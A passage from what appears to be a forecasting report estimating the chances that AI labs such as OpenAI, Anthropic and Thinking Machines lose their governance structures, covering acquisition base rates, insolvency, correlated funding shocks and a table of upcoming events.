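If the two companies decided independently, the chance that at least one dropped the status would be 1 − 0.971 × 0.971, or 5.7%. Their decisions are not quite independent, because both are Delaware companies competing for the same investors, and if one dropped the status and its share price rose, the other's shareholders would notice. This link lowers the chance of at least one change to about 5%.

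Halving the base rate gives 3%, while doubling it and removing the consent discount gives 16%. Neither company's investors have an obvious reason to want the change.

### Thinking Machines

Will another organisation buy Thinking Machines or take its technology and staff through a licence-and-hire deal? The answer is yes if one organisation acquires more than half of the company's votes or substantially all of its assets. It is also yes if a company licenses Thinking Machines' technology and, within six months before or after, hires Mira Murati and at least a quarter of the technical staff. Minority investments and hiring without a licence do not count.

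Four of the fourteen labs, DeepMind, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, were either sold to a larger company or lost their leaders to one in a hiring and licensing deal. This count excludes xAI's sale to SpaceX because Musk controlled both companies. All four labs were between two and four years old at the time. Thinking Machines will enter that age range in February 2027, when it turns two.

The labs had four events in the roughly 17 lab-years they spent at those ages, or 23% a year. Choosing an age band after seeing the data is risky, since almost any group of four events will cluster somewhere. But this cluster has a plausible explanation, which is that a lab's first big investment tends to run out at about that age. The forecast uses a weighted average of 10.2%, with a quarter of the weight on the age-band rate, a quarter on dual-class mergers (4.0%) and half on the ordinary record (6.8%).

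Only Murati has to agree to a deal. According to the Harvard paper that Gioino describes, neither she nor Ilya Sutskever set up a guardian for the mission after leaving OpenAI. Her control of the board makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible but would not stop a sale she wanted, so the consent factor is 1. Sutskever's refusal to sell Safe Superintelligence to Meta shows how much depends on one person's preferences, which outsiders can't observe well.

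A third of the team has left, which gives a ratio of 1.2. The forecast ranges from 11% using only the dual-class rate to 49% using only the age-band rate.

### Mergers, insolvency and government control

Some events would end a company before the change in the question could happen. Thinking Machines might close without finding a buyer, for example, and nobody could then acquire it. Suppose the yearly chance of that is 3%, a guess. If h is the average rate of the event in the question (10.9% a year for Thinking Machines, with the signal included), c is the rate of the competing outcome and t is the number of years, then

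probability = h / (h + c) × (1 − exp(−(h + c) × t))

This gives 0.109 / 0.139 × (1 − exp(−0.139 × 3.07)), or 27%, compared with 28% when closure is ignored. The correction would matter much more over ten years, or for a lab close to running out of money.

A merger would usually resolve the questions about OpenAI and Anthropic rather than pre-empt them. The OpenAI question would resolve yes if a buyer took over most of the company's business and the Foundation couldn't appoint all of the buyer's directors. Few organisations could buy a company worth more than $1 trillion, so the chance of a merger is about 1.5% for each company. The forecast for PBC status assumes that a third of such mergers would end that status.

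An owner can also sell or spin off the business and leave its guardian in place. Unilever eventually spun off its ice-cream operations, which moved the dispute with Ben & Jerry's independent board to another company. At OpenAI, a sale of material assets would need the approval of the Foundation's directors.

Insolvency would be slow to end a lab's original governance structure. In an American bankruptcy reorganisation, a company's directors usually stay in office while it negotiates with creditors, and the old shares typically lose their rights only when the final plan takes effect. OpenAI is more exposed to insolvency than Anthropic, since Radar Digital puts its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. The base rates for Danish companies already include business failures, so the forecasts add no extra probability for insolvency.

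The forecasts add 0.5% for a government takeover because none of the reference classes contains one. The US government has already had a serious dispute with a lab. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. Such a designation is very different from choosing a company's directors. A new rule on releasing models would not count as a takeover either, unless it changed who appoints the board.

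### Shocks that hit several labs at once

People often estimate the chance that at least one lab will change its governance structure by treating the labs as independent, which can be very inaccurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of five labs has a 10% chance of changing within three years. If they were independent, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Now suppose there is a 15% chance of a shock, such as a collapse in AI funding, and that a shock would give each lab a 50% chance of changing its governance structure. Each lab's chance without a shock must then be 2.9% to keep the average at 10%.

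| | Independent labs | Labs that share a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each lab | 10% | 10% |
| At least one changes | 41% | 26% |
| Three or more change | 0.9% | 7.5% |

The shared shock makes it less likely that any lab changes its structure, but about eight times as likely that most of them change together. The calculation that treats the labs as independent understates the risk for someone who needs only one lab to keep its structure.

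Funding is the most likely source of such a shock. OpenAI's funding round is short of its target, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and were trading near $88 by the end of that week. Neither company is in trouble because of this, but a long fall in AI share prices would make it harder for both to raise money, and Thinking Machines would probably be affected first. An amendment to Delaware's corporate statute or a serious AI accident that led the federal government to intervene could also affect both large companies at once.

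The chance that at least one of the Foundation and the trust loses its power would be 13.5% if the two events were independent, and 8% if the Foundation lost its power only when the trust did too. About 12% is a reasonable estimate, since the attorneys general protect the Foundation and a private agreement protects the trust.

### Events to watch

The effects below assume that each event happened today. The forecasts should also fall as time passes without a change. If there has been no change at Anthropic by the end of 2027, its forecast should fall from 8% to about 5%.

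| Date | Event | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Holders of about 1.3 billion Anthropic shares become free to sell, in four batches | Trust: none |
| January 2027 | New four-year terms begin for the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Foundation: up to 8% if either office seems willing to reopen the 2025 conditions |
| Early 2027 | Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, and holders of another 1.7 billion shares become free to sell | Trust: none |
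| First half of 2027 | OpenAI's listing papers become public before the listing | Foundation: down to 4% if it keeps every appointment, up to about 75% if other shareholders get a seat |
| June and October 2027 | One year since Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs became trustees, when their terms should be up for renewal | Trust: up to 10% if most trustees leave together, otherwise none |
| Summer of each year | Delaware usually amends its corporate statute | PBC status: down to 4% if legislators restore the two-thirds vote |
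| By 25 September 2027 | Anthropic's second $450 million copyright settlement payment is due | None |
| November 2028 | California's next regular statewide ballot | Foundation: down by less than a point if voters approve state oversight of AI nonprofits |
| No date | OpenAI completes its funding round | Foundation: up to 10% if investors demand changes to the board, otherwise slightly down |
| No date | OpenAI asks the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement | Foundation: up to 23%, or 52% if the request covers board appointments |
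| No date | California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack ends | Foundation: down to 5% if OpenAI accepts new conditions, yes if the state gains the right to choose a director |
| No date | An appeal court rules on Musk's case, if he appeals | Foundation: up by at most a point if the court revives it |
| No date | Anthropic's trust fills its empty trustee position | Trust: down by less than half a point |
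| No date | Thinking Machines' funding round closes or collapses | Thinking Machines: down to 24% if it closes, up to 37% if it collapses |

The share sales could push down Anthropic's share price, but they have almost no bearing on who controls the company. MarketWatch counts 7.73 billion Class A shares, with 49.9% of the general votes between them. Even a buyer who acquired all 3 billion shares in the first five batches would have at most about a fifth of the general votes and no say over the trust's four seats. The settlement payment, whose due date was reported by AllMind, is less than half a percent of what Anthropic kept from its share sales.

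OpenAI's filing to list its shares is the most informative event with an approximate date. It should show whether public shareholders will get to vote on directors. If that vote requires a change to the 2025 conditions, lawyers will have settled the change with the attorneys general before the filing. Gioino also mentions several wrongful death suits against OpenAI. These could be expensive, but the plaintiffs are not asking to change who appoints the board, so the suits belong in a forecast of OpenAI's finances.

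Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that would follow each outcome of a pending event, weighted by the chance of each outcome. If Thinking Machines' round has a 75% chance of closing, and the forecast would move to 24% if it closes and 37% if it doesn't, the average is 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 27%, the same as today's forecast. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise the forecast. The same test works for the listing papers. A 2% chance of a jump to 75% and a 98% chance of a fall to 4% average to between 5% and 6%, close to the current figure.
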